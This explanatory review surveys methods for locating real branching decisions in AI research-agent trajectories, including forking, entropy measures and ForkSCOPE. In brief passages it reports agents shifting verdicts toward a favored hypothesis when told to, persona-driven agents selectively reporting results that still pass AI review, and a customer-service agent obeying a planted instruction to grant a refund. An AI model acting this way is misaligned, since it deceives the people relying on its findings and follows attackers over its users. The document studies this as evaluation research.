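# Locating genuine branching decisions in long AI research agent trajectories

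## What counts as a branching decision in an agent's research run?

An AI research agent is a language model that works through a research task over many steps, using tools to read files, write code, run experiments and inspect the results. A person sets the goal, such as lowering a model's error on a dataset, and the agent pursues it with little or no help. A script then scores the finished work, and this score is the outcome measure. An evaluator can use it to judge the run as a whole, but it is a poor guide to the agent's choices along the way, because a coding mistake can make a sound idea score badly, and a bad idea can score well by luck.

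Some evaluators care more about research judgment, which is the ability to choose well among questions, experiments, interpretations and changes of course before the results are known. To test it, they pick a step in a recorded run and either ask for a choice or let the agent continue from there several times. Picking the step is hard because a run may contain hundreds, and testing judgment at most of them would measure almost nothing, since the agent is only reading a file, fixing a typo or waiting for a job.

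### Freezing and forking a run

The full record of one run, in order, is its trajectory. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes it as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here s₀ is the starting state (instructions, tool descriptions, messages so far), each a is an action, each o is what the environment returned, such as a training log, and y is the final score. The agent draws every action from its policy, a probability distribution over next actions given everything before, so two runs from the same start will usually diverge. The log records a run as a single sequence, even where the work was not linear. *Atlas* (2026) presents an interface for reading such logs that shows a run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and branches for the paths the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out.

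An evaluator freezes a run by cutting the record at a chosen step, called the fork point, and hiding everything after it. The evaluator can then use the remaining record, called the prefix, in two ways.

The one that needs less compute is to show a model the prefix and ask it to choose between written options. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Taste-Bench, a benchmark of 502 such questions drawn from recorded software and machine-learning runs whose later course shows which option did better. Among the research questions that compare two attempts at one task, the median fork comes after 56 steps, and one in ten comes after more than 132. *Thomson* (2026) describes a related procedure for agents that write research reports, in which several models each complete the same recorded prefix. Sharing the prefix means the completions differ in one decision, whereas two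 independent runs differ in dozens.

The other use is to restore the run at the fork point and continue from each option until it gets a score. For its tool-use tasks, *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) copied the saved environment once per option, forced the agent's next turn into that option, and then removed the restriction. It collected 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 decision points. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), also on tool use, keeps the recorded choice, samples two alternatives, and allows randomness only at the fork; afterwards the agent always takes its most probable output. This removes a lot of noise, but it values each option by one fixed way of continuing, which may not resemble the agent's usual range of behaviour.

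The text of the prefix is enough for asking about a decision, but running continuations also requires restoring what the agent changed outside the conversation. As Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox*, trimming the message history does not bring back a deleted file or remove an installed package. Files and running processes have to be restored together, because if only the files are restored, a live process still holds contents that no longer exist on disk. For each fork in its software tasks, the test runner in *SWE-Shift* (2026) saves the workspace, the controller's state, the available tools, the agent's history, and the settings and counters. For a research run, the saved state must also include any training job under way at the fork.

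*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact standard for a faithful fork. A sandbox is forkable at horizon h if any fixed sequence of h actions has the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original one. Even in a perfect sandbox, the model can still make a replayed run differ from the original. Shah notes that hosted models vary between calls even with sampling randomness turned off, and so reports how often a replayed run repeats the recorded actions instead of assuming that it does.

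### Four conditions

The central quantity is the expected outcome of an option, which Pan and colleagues write as E[U | hₜ, cᵢ], where U is the outcome measure, hₜ the prefix up to step t, and cᵢ one of the options. It is the average score over many continuations that start from this prefix and take this option. The average depends on which agent continues the run. Li and colleagues make this explicit by writing Q^π(s, a) for the expected final return of action a in state s when policy π makes all later choices. For example, a difficult experiment can be the better option for a strong agent but the worse one for an agent that will carry it out badly.

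A step is a branching decision if it meets four conditions.

A branching decision needs at least two options that a competent researcher might take. Pan and colleagues had a language model search the trajectories for forks and told it to reject any fork where one option was a strawman. In their example, an agent has just seen a "not found" error for a program, so no one would propose calling the same program again.

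The options must also answer the same subproblem. "Use a lower learning rate" and "plot the loss curve" are both possible next steps, but they do not compete. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) maps the choices in large collections of data analyses. Under its "foreclosure test", two options belong to different forks if one competent analyst could do both in one script. The test suits finished analyses better than research in progress, where an agent could often do both given time but must choose because its budget is limited.

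Third, the options' expected outcomes must differ, which one continuation per option cannot establish. If two options each succeed half the time, a single pair of continuations will end differently in half of all cases. An evaluator who keeps only those pairs will see a winner and a loser even though the options are equally good. *Agents' Last Doubt* acknowledges the same limit in its own data, where each label is one observed outcome rather than an expected utility.

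The last condition is that later steps do not erase the difference. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with the video game Pong. While the ball is far away, the direction the paddle moves hardly matters because the player has time to correct, but when the ball is close, a wrong move loses the point. If U is measured at the end of the run, the third condition already covers this one, because a repairable mistake and a good move then have the same expected outcome. This condition still needs stating because evaluators like to save money by stopping early. In one of their comparisons, Li and colleagues scored continuations of software tasks after only two, four or eight further steps, and a gap at that range may not last to the end of the run.

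### Unsure, important, lasting

Three quantities are easy to run together here: how unsure the agent is, how much the choice matters, and how long its effect lasts.

Uncertainty is a property of the policy. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which grows as the distribution spreads out. An agent choosing between two options has an entropy of 1 bit if both are equally likely and 0.08 bits if the odds are 99 to 1.

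A decision's importance is how much the expected outcome differs between its options. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this criticality, and defines it for a state as the variability of expected return across the available actions. It is zero when there is only one action or when all actions do equally well. An agent's choice between two file names can have maximum entropy without affecting the outcome. Real analytic choices can also matter little. When Balaji and colleagues mapped 204 AI-written analyses of one football dataset, the method for estimating standard errors had the largest measured influence on the verdict, while the choice of which variables to adjust for had no detectable influence (p = 0.41).

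The reverse case is worse for anyone testing judgment: an agent that is sure of itself, wrong, and about to lose the run over it. Redrawing the action will not reveal the problem. If the agent took option 1, and its policy gives that option probability p and option 2 the rest, then a fresh draw changes the expected outcome by

(1 − p) × (E[U | h, c₂] − E[U | h, c₁])

So the measured effect depends on both the step's importance and the agent's uncertainty. At p = 0.99 it is a hundredth of the true gap, and at p = 1 it is zero. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates the p = 1 case on an artificial four-step chain. Once a step's policy has collapsed to a single action, redrawing that step has exactly zero effect, however decisive the step is. Mahale interprets such a zero as "the absence of a measurement". An evaluator has to force the other option to find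 the gap.

How long a decision's effect lasts is a separate property. A bad choice of dataset may affect every later experiment, while a bad batch size may only crash one job. The effect ends when the agent repairs the choice or makes it irrelevant. The commitment point is the last step at which choosing again would still detectably change the outcome, and it may come well after the choice itself. The fork's time horizon is how far past the fork one must see before the better option is clearly justified. It can be a single step even when the consequences last until the end of the run.

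### A damaged embedding matrix

One published Taste-Bench question comes from a task that gives the agent a GPT-2 language model with a tampered embedding matrix, the table that holds one row of numbers for each vocabulary token. The tampering raised the model's loss on held-out web text from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent may train on a supplied set of text and consult a smaller, undamaged GPT-2, but it may not download anything. Its score is log(validation loss − 1.5), and lower is better.

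By step 73 the agent has tried replacing the matrix with random numbers, which made things worse (11.50). At step 74 it lists four other options: train the embeddings, which had timed out before; use the small model as a guide; look for patterns in the damage; or check whether the rows were permuted. It then compares the two models and finds that the damaged matrix's rows are much shorter on average than the small model's (norms of 1.92 against 3.96). At step 77 it concludes that the rows do not seem to be simply permuted and that someone may have scaled the matrix down. At step 78 it sets out to test whether the matrix was scaled.

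Option A is to keep the damaged matrix and fine-tune it on the text, with the rest of the model frozen. Option B is to try a range of rescalings of the matrix and keep the best. In the recorded attempts, 200 iterations of fine-tuning brought the loss to 7.38, and the best rescaling brought it to 10.15.

The scaling hypothesis was wrong. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei et al., 2026), which studies agents on the same task, says the damage consisted of shuffling the matrix's 50,257 rows. Shuffling rows does not change their lengths, so the short rows the agent noticed were also in the healthy large model. Multiplying the matrix by a number could not repair it either, because the rows would still be in the wrong order.

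| State of the model | Validation loss | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| As the agent received it | 10.5 | 2.20 |
| Best rescaling (option B) | 10.15 | 2.16 |
| Fine-tuned matrix (option A) | 7.38 | 1.77 |
| Official solution | 2.80 | 0.26 |
| Best human result | 2.67 | 0.16 |
| Before the damage | 2.55 | 0.05 |

Both options at the fork were plausible, which is one of the four conditions. The fork makes a good test question because the prefix, if anything, favors the worse option. Training had already timed out, and the agent had just found what looked like evidence of scaling.

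Both options also address the same subproblem, how to recover the matrix. But they fail the foreclosure test, because a researcher could run the sweep first and then fine-tune the best result. They compete only for the agent's limited time. The two attempts also may not have been at quite the same point when they diverged, since Pan and colleagues take the prefix from the attempt that ended better and describe option B as a "finer" sweep, which presupposes a coarser one.

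The record holds only one run per option, so the expected outcomes have to be estimated from single observations, 7.38 and 10.15, rather than averages. In this case, knowing how the two options work makes up for much of the missing data. Rescaling cannot undo a shuffle, however many times the sweep is repeated, while training adjusts each row separately and can move it toward where it should be. The direction of the difference is therefore hard to doubt, but its size is less certain, since a different learning rate or timeout could have changed it a good deal.

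Whether later steps would erase the difference depends on the agent. The damaged matrix is still on disk after a failed sweep, and an agent with time left can go back and train it. Liu and colleagues recorded something close to this with two agents running a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. One tried early on to reconstruct the permutation, got only 43 distinct values for 50,257 rows, and gave up. After three hours it had a score of 0.250, while the other agent, which never tried, had 0.246. The early dead end had made little difference to the score, but both agents had the official recipe to fall back on, and no agent had reached that recipe in 19 earlier runs that Liu and colleagues catalogued. The research runs in Taste-Bench come from models between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, plus DeepSeek V3. The fork was probably a branching decision for agents of that kind, though it might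 only delay a current agent briefly.

The table also shows that a correct answer to this question only means choosing a loss of 7.38 over one of 10.15. A loss of 2.80 was attainable on the task, but none of the options led to it.

### Steps that only look like decisions

By contrast, the same agent doesn't make a branching decision when it opens the training script before the small model's settings, because it can read both within seconds, in either order, and end up in the same place. Li and colleagues build this intuition into their rule for picking fork points in software tasks, which gives file edits the largest bonus and passive reads none. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but action type alone doesn't determine whether a step meets the four conditions. Reading a file is a branching decision if the file holds the one decisive clue and the agent would otherwise never open it.

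The command that starts the 200 iterations of fine-tuning carries out a choice the agent had already made, but it is easier to mistake for a branching decision because it uses the computing time and the loss falls right after it. Shah warns of the same mistake with a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction, decides to grant a refund, and issues it one step later. Someone who blames the step that issues the refund misses the decision to grant it. A step that carries out a decision can still contain smaller choices. If the agent could do only one training run, the number of iterations might well have been a branching decision too.

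Evaluators have four families of methods for finding branching decisions. They can read the agent's written plans and notes for places where it names alternatives and chooses one. They can flag steps where the policy's entropy is high. They can sample many continuations from successive prefixes of the run and find where both the continuations and their outcomes diverge. Or they can work in hindsight from runs that succeeded or failed, as *UI-Voyager* (2026) does for agents that operate graphical interfaces, by finding the step where a failed run reached the same screen as a successful one but took a different action.

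## Do the agent's written plans show where it decides?

The simplest way to pick fork points is to look for places where the agent writes down what it will do next, such as a to-do list, a plan message or a statement of the next hypothesis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) quotes an agent that was studying immigration and support for welfare. The agent had found weak effects, suspected that differences between countries were distorting them, and wrote "Next: introduce country and wave fixed effects to isolate within-country variation." An evaluator could freeze the run just before that sentence and ask what to try next. Candid’s fork points are even easier to find in research agents that use tree search, where a program keeps a tree of attempted solutions and repeatedly has the model extend one of them. Each node is a candidate, though many nodes are only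 bug fixes.

The method takes little work, since one pass through the log will find the plans and a person can check the result by reading it. Sometimes the agent also writes down the alternatives. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code and Codex each analyzed the same immigration data 20 times. The agents had to decide whether to put the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving into one statistical model or two. Claude Code usually planned to use one model and keep separate models as a check. Codex planned the reverse, because the two measures are correlated. Both plans involve a real choice and include both options and a reason.

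A list of options can still leave out the one that matters. In the run on the damaged embedding matrix, the agent listed four ideas at step 74, including fine-tuning but not rescaling, which it set out to test at step 78. An evaluator who froze the run at step 74 and used the list as the set of choices would have missed one of the two options in the later fork.

### Asking a model to pick the steps

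Keyword searches miss plans that the agent phrases unusually, so an evaluator can have a language model read the run instead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *ATLaS* (unrelated to the log-reading interface *Atlas*) to choose training data. They gave GPT-4o complete expert trajectories and told it to summarize the plan and its subgoals, then select at most 30% of the steps and justify each choice. It could choose steps from four categories: plan creation, critical observation, critical action and self-correction.

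They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the selected steps only. It averaged 65.9 on the kinds of task it had trained on and 38.4 on unfamiliar tasks, against 60.5 and 36.2 for the same model trained on every step. Training on the 30% of steps that were most surprising to the small model gave much lower scores, 53.2 and 22.1. So GPT-4o's selection contained useful information about which steps matter.

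That falls well short of showing that it found branching decisions. The tasks were text games, household simulators, web shopping and simple tool use, not research. A step can be worth imitating because the small model could not have produced it, even if there was no plausible alternative. The gain also came from all four categories together, so it is little evidence about plans in particular. And 30% of a 300-step run is 90 steps, far too many to fork.

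A more basic problem with treating plan creation as a sign of a decision is that most plans contain steps rather than options. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) distinguish four planning modes in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*. In three of them, the agent writes a fixed sequence, a sequence it revises as it goes, or a set of subgoals for separate workers. In the fourth, called search, it writes several candidate plans side by side. An agent that plans to reproduce a bug, patch it and test the patch has set the order of its work without choosing between rival approaches.

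The evaluator then has to supply the missing alternatives, and people seem to be bad at this. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 participants AI-written data analyses and asked what they would try next. The participants rarely suggested a different analytic choice unless the interface had shown them some. Someone reading a confident plan in a research log probably has similar trouble thinking of alternatives.

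### Plans and what the agent then does

If an agent ignores its plan, the plan is a poor guide to its decisions. Oota and colleagues tested how often agents follow their plans by having three models write plans, then giving each plan to an ordinary agent loop that did not enforce it. A run counted as following its plan if every checkable step occurred in the declared order, even with extra actions in between. On software bugs, only 12% to 25% of runs did so, depending on the model, compared with 22% to 27% in a household simulator and 28% to 68% on two web-browsing benchmarks. Long plans were followed least often. With Qwen3.6 on software bugs, 48% of the shortest plans were followed, but fewer than 4% of those with more than ten steps.

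This test is strict because an agent fails it whether it skips one redundant check or abandons its whole approach. But research runs are long, and these numbers give little reason to trust a plan written at step 5 to describe what the agent does at step 150.

Alizadeh and colleagues compared how many statistical models agents planned and fitted in actual research. Claude Code planned about 20 models per run, judging by the outcomes and immigration measures in its plans. It fitted 53 on average and exceeded its plan every time. Codex planned about 19 and fitted 18 on average, but single runs ranged from 2 to 58. The count of planned models leaves out robustness checks that many plans described in words, so it probably exaggerates how far Claude Code departed from its plans.

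The plans often lack a rule for turning many estimates into one verdict, which is a more serious omission. Only 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained such a rule, and none of Codex's did. In a second experiment, the researchers told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts in favor of the hypothesis rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, while its estimates hardly changed. Twelve of those 20 plans had no verdict rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended with a verdict supporting the hypothesis. The agent reached these verdicts after planning, when it interpreted its results, so an evaluator who froze only plan messages would not test that step.

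Other consequential steps look too trivial to plan. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a coding agent whose command to change directory failed silently at step 2. According to the paper, the agent fully committed to the wrong directory at step 6, but the first error message came at step 23. No plan message would have led an evaluator to step 2. That step was arguably a slip rather than a choice between two plausible options, but checking the directory would have saved the run.

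### Decisions in the code but not in the prose

Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to recover decisions from code, so it can also measure how many of them the prose leaves out. Most of the analyses they used come from *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), in which four language models produced 4,946 analyses of three datasets. Each agent worked alone on a fixed question, under one of five prompts that ranged from expressing skepticism about the hypothesis to openly encouraging the agent to search for support. Balaji and colleagues took 204 of these analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. They added 19 analyses by human teams who had studied the same question and shared their scripts.

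ForkSCOPE is a series of language-model prompts and ordinary scripts. It first assigns every line of an analysis script either to a decision, such as dropping players with no skin-tone rating, or to a category of non-decisions, such as loading files or drawing plots. It divides the written report into claims in a similar way and links each decision in the code to any claim that describes it. A decision with no linked claim is a silent decision. The links also show where the report describes a choice differently from the code.

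At this point nearly every decision has its own wording, so the next stage merges paraphrases. Two descriptions become one option if swapping one for the other would not change what the analysis did. In unclear cases, the model keeps the descriptions separate, because a wrong merge would create false agreement.

In the last stage, a model applies the foreclosure test to group rival options into forks. A program then checks the groups against the runs and separates any options that appear together in two or more scripts, since those can't be rivals. Repeated fits that an analyst declares as robustness checks don't count, because otherwise every careful analyst would seem to have taken both sides of a fork. The 223 analyses yielded 3,946 individual decisions, which reduced to 777 options and 317 forks.

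Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the code's decisions from the prose alone for agents and 53% for humans. Yet only 7% to 9% of decisions were silent, meaning the prose didn't mention them. Both results are possible if many reports mention a choice too vaguely for someone without the script to identify it. For example, "We adjusted for player characteristics" mentions covariates without specifying which ones.

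The silent share is the less reliable number. It roughly doubled when the researchers switched the model that read the scripts from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet, and they have not established which reading is more accurate. All of these figures come from reports written at the end of a run. Plans may reveal fewer decisions because the agent has not yet met the details, or more because they can include ideas that it later drops. The 64% is therefore only a rough guide to how much an evaluator would miss by reading plans.

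Silent decisions tend to be small. In AI-written data analysis, *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) traces part of the variation between results to different ways of sorting tied records, which changed which records counted as first occurrences. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) points out that nothing in generated code marks where the model made a choice or shows which option it took. For example, a function that returns the nth item of a series has to count from either zero or one, even if nobody considered which to use.

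Human researchers leave out such details too. When Alizadeh and colleagues had agents reproduce a published study, the agents had to guess four choices about the sample that neither the article nor its supplement reported. One was how to treat an income code of 999,996, which meant "no answer". Different defensible guesses changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome.

### Which of the 317 forks are worth testing?

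Most of the forks appeared in only a few analyses. Balaji and colleagues call a fork pivotal if at least 25% of analyses reach it and its effective number of options is above 1.5. The effective number is

1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of analyses that took option i. It counts options by how evenly the analyses split between them, so a fork with one popular option and one rare option scores little more than 1. "Never reached this fork" counts as an option too. Suppose 40% of analyses drop incomplete records, 20% fill in the missing values, and 40% never deal with missing data. The effective number is 1 / (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16) = 2.78, and the fork is pivotal.

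| Took option A | Took option B | Never reached the fork | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 95% | 5% | 0% | 1.10 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.78 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.00 |

The bottom row shows a weakness in this definition. Every analysis that reached the fork took the same option, yet the fork scores as high as an even split. If between 25% and just under 79% of analyses reach a fork, it clears the 1.5 threshold for effective options, even if they all choose the same option there. Sometimes that is reasonable, since ignoring missing data is a choice. But the threshold excluded only one of the 18 forks that met the coverage requirement, so "pivotal" here mostly means that many analyses reached the fork.

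The 17 pivotal forks predicted about 26% of the variation in verdicts among analyses held out from the fit (a cross-validated R² of 0.262). A wider set of 36 forks, which included rare but clear-cut choices, raised this to 29%. The pivotal forks predicted only 3% of the variation in the size of the estimated effect. A short list of common forks therefore explains some of the variation in verdicts, but not most of it.

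Even the 26% is not a causal effect, because the agents chose their own methods and some had instructions to look for support for the hypothesis. An agent with those instructions might prefer a certain way of computing standard errors and also be quick to conclude that the hypothesis was supported, which would make the method look more influential than it is. Testing for this would require forcing the agent to use each method and then letting the run continue.

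### Fixed lists and lists built from the runs

An alternative that takes less work than ForkSCOPE is to list decisions in advance and look for them in each run. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' choices this way. According to Balaji and colleagues, the list for the football data had 21 slots, and 33% of the 1,120 items extracted from 207 analyses fitted none of them. They also compared their forks with a shorter codebook of 11 decisions. ForkSCOPE found at least 91% of those, but 60% of its most-visited decision points had no counterpart in the codebook. More than half of all analyses reached some of the missing ones.

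Fixed lists can still do well on a question that researchers already understand. Miao and colleagues described each of 4,392 analyses of the immigration data along seven dimensions, such as the immigration measure and the countries included. A classifier could predict from these choices whether the estimated effect was positive or negative, with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same question, Alizadeh and colleagues found that a list of 15 decisions explained 22% of the variation in estimates within a Codex run but only about 1% within a Claude Code run, so a list that works for one agent may explain very little of the variation in another's estimates. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since predicting a sign is easier than predicting a size, and the classifier could use combinations of choices that a simpler regression would miss.

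Building the list from the runs has its own drawbacks. ForkSCOPE's model calls for the 223 analyses cost $804. Repeating the grouping stage ten times on identical input produced between 281 and 317 forks, although a complete second build recovered all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached. Three human raters also found that some forks combined separate choices, such as which variables to include and how to transform them.

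ForkSCOPE has a larger limitation for testing an agent's judgment. It needs many analyses of the same question, and it locates a decision in the finished script, while an evaluator needs the step in the trajectory where the agent made that decision. Someone has to trace the line of code back to the edit that introduced it, and the agent may have decided several steps before that edit.

A fixed list is better for comparing agents on one well-studied task. For unfamiliar research, a list built from the runs is safer, if there are enough of them.

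### What a finished script no longer contains

A finished script contains only the decisions that survived. If an agent spends two hours on one approach and then deletes the code, ForkSCOPE will find no fork there, even if giving up that approach was the best decision of the run.

Miao and colleagues show that final reports can fail to reveal how an agent's choices shaped its result. Each of their agents worked through ten rounds, fitted ten models per round, and then chose one of the hundred to report. Some agents were given a persona that believed immigration strengthens support for welfare, and others one that believed the opposite. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened over the following rounds as each group tried different models, and it widened again when the agents picked which result to report. Yet across four such questions, 86% of the final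 reports passed an AI review for major methodological errors.

Methods that look for one decisive planning step are poorly suited to this case, because no single round produced the gap. Freezing at one round's plan would capture only a small part of it. The choice of which result to report is a better candidate for a decisive step, because it is a single step with a hundred recorded options.

Evaluators who have the full trajectory can recover much of this by running the same kind of extraction on every saved version of the script, or on every command. This would show abandoned approaches as well as surviving ones, but not options the agent never considered.

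### Does the agent decide before it writes the plan?

Even a complete plan may not show where the agent decides, because the model may have settled on an option before writing about it. Several experiments from 2026 test this by interrupting a model's reasoning and forcing an immediate answer.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forced answers partway through the reasoning of an agent that had to fetch a key and reach a goal in a small grid world. The reasoning explicitly stated the chosen move in 753 decisions. In all but one of these, the forced answer had already settled on that move, typically 523 tokens before the statement. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at least once in only 32%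 of queries, and almost never on questions about which tool to use. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that answers often became stable in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. The grid-world agent settled more gradually, changing its preferred move an average of six times before the last change.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two small models. Even before a model had produced any reasoning, the classifier could usually predict whether it would call a tool. Pushing the activations toward the other choice reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the models' reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asks for a song, but the only available tool sets the volume. The unaltered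 model explains that it can't play music. After the push, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100.

These experiments tested small models making quick choices from short lists. Choosing a research direction takes longer and depends on results that do not exist when the run begins, so a model has less opportunity to settle everything in advance. A step can also be a branching decision even if the agent already had a preference, since a confident agent can still be wrong. But the experiments do undermine the idea that an agent makes its choice when it writes the sentence announcing its plan.

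A good reply in favor of plans is that the text can constrain what the agent does afterwards, however it made the decision. When Okcu and colleagues took reasoning from one decision and inserted it into another, the model's forced answer followed the inserted text. Editing the model's internal activations had much less effect.

The best evidence that plans affect whole runs comes from software. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) varied the plan in the agent's instructions across 21,120 bug-fixing runs. The agents often departed from the plan, but all four models fixed fewer bugs without it, and repeating it every five steps helped. When the plan left out the step of reproducing the bug, two of the models reproduced bugs less often than they did with no plan, so the shortened plan suppressed a step they would otherwise have taken. The researchers supplied these plans,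 and an agent may treat its own notes differently.

The two sets of findings suggest that an evaluator should cut the run before the turn in which the plan appears, not between the reasoning and the plan. A prefix that includes the reasoning already contains the case for one option, and the model will tend to follow it. To test the other option, the evaluator can write a plan for it into the record and let the agent continue. Agents often drift from their plans, so the evaluator should check that the agent carried out the inserted plan before comparing scores. Resampling single sentences of the reasoning can show in more detail which parts of the text the agent's choice depends on.

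## Does high entropy mark a real decision?

Evaluators can use entropy to look for fork points without relying on what the agent wrote about its plans. The reasoning is that if the policy spreads its probability over several next actions, the agent is choosing between them. An evaluator can rank the steps of a run by entropy and freeze the top few. This doesn't require a second model to read the log, and it can also find decisions the agent didn't write about, provided entropy was high when it made them.

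Entropy can be high over wording as easily as over a research choice, and it can be low at a choice that ruins the run. How often it misleads depends partly on what the evaluator measures it over.

### Tokens, actions and meanings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score z for every token v in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

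p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(w) / T)

The sum runs over all tokens w. T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when raised and sharpens it when lowered. The token entropy at position t is the entropy of this distribution:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v | prefix) log p(v | prefix)

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. Much of the research uses natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, equals 1.44 bits.

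An agent's action takes many tokens, and different strings of tokens can amount to the same action. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a training method called GACA, separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If X is the agent's full response in situation s, and U is the action that the environment executes after parsing it, then

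H(X | s) = H(U | s) + H(X | U, s)

H(U | s) measures uncertainty about what to do, and H(X | U, s) measures uncertainty about how to write it. An evaluator can also merge actions that mean the same thing before computing the entropy. Semantic entropy, developed for final answers, uses the same idea.

Suppose the agent with the damaged embedding matrix had four possible responses at its fork, with these invented probabilities:

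| Response | Probability | Parsed action | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try scale factors 0.5 to 2 | 0.3 | Sweep to 2 | Rescale |
| The same command, arguments reordered | 0.3 | Sweep to 2 | Rescale |
| Try scale factors 0.5 to 3 | 0.2 | Sweep to 3 | Rescale |
| Fine-tune the matrix | 0.2 | Fine-tune | Fine-tune |

The entropy is 1.97 bits over responses, 1.37 bits over parsed actions and 0.72 bits over meanings. Merging responses can only lower the entropy, and someone has to judge which differences are safe to ignore. If a factor of 2.5 had fixed the problem, merging the two sweeps would have hidden the decision.

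### Five wordings and one habit

An agent about to launch a training script could write the command in five equivalent ways, each with probability 0.2. The entropy over responses is then log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, but there is no decision because all five commands are the same action, so the entropy over actions is zero.

Now consider an agent that has just obtained a surprisingly good test result. In 95% of draws it runs a larger version of the same experiment, and in 5% it first checks whether test data leaked into the training set. The entropy is

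−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits

Ranking by response entropy puts the choice of wording far above the habit of checking for leaked test data. But if test data did leak, every later experiment builds on a false result, so the check may matter more than anything else the agent does that day.

Measuring entropy over actions removes the wording step from the ranking but barely helps with the habit, which still ranks below a toss-up between two file names, at 1 bit. Sampling may not even reveal that the agent had an alternative, since about 19% of batches of 32 fresh responses would contain no leak check.

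### Forking tokens and pivotal tokens

The term "forking token" originally meant a token where swapping in another probable token leads to a very different outcome, whatever the entropy at that position. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used it this way in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They found such tokens in GPT-3.5's answers by resampling from every position. Some were content words, but others were unremarkable, such as an opening parenthesis.

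The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a related search for "pivotal tokens". The search estimates the chance of a correct answer before and after a stretch of text by sampling completions and checking them. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, it splits the stretch and repeats the test on each part, down to single tokens. In one solution by GPT-4o, the word "negative" turned a probable failure into a probable success, although the model had only a 31% chance of writing it. Pivotal tokens often aren't mistakes, and some commit the model to a valid method that it carries out less reliably.

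In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) called high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". They had the reasoning model Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics problems and collected over a million tokens of its output. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% exceeded 0.672 nats, which is nearly the entropy of a coin flip between two tokens. The tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often open a new line of reasoning. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere.

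Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that scored well, but updated the model only on the top 20% of tokens by entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with training on all tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model did 11 points better on the 2025 problems. Training on the other 80% worked badly. This is good evidence that high-entropy tokens matter for training, but weaker evidence that they are decisions. Reinforcement learning can hardly change a token that the model already writes almost every time, so the other 80% would contribute little whether or not the high-entropy tokens are decisions.

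### What else raises token entropy

Most high-entropy tokens are probably not decisions about strategy. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labeled tokens by function and found that most planning tokens were among the 30% with the highest entropy, but under 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. An evaluator who flags high-entropy tokens will therefore catch most planning tokens, along with many more that have nothing to do with planning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example in which the model's probability is split between "company" and "company's".

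Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split token entropy into parts to see how much of it comes from connecting words and formatting. If s is the probability that the next token belongs to that group, then

H = H_b(s) + s × H_connective + (1 − s) × H_content

H_b(s) is the uncertainty about whether a connective comes next, H_connective is the uncertainty about which one, and H_content is the uncertainty about the substance if no connective comes. In the paper's constructed example, the model may or may not insert a connective at one position, but the content is nearly settled (0.08 nats). At another position, the content is uncertain (1.34 nats). Raw entropy is still higher at the first position.

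In models trained heavily on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. Deleting them from the ranking would be a mistake, because "wait" can begin a change of course. In one such model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token.

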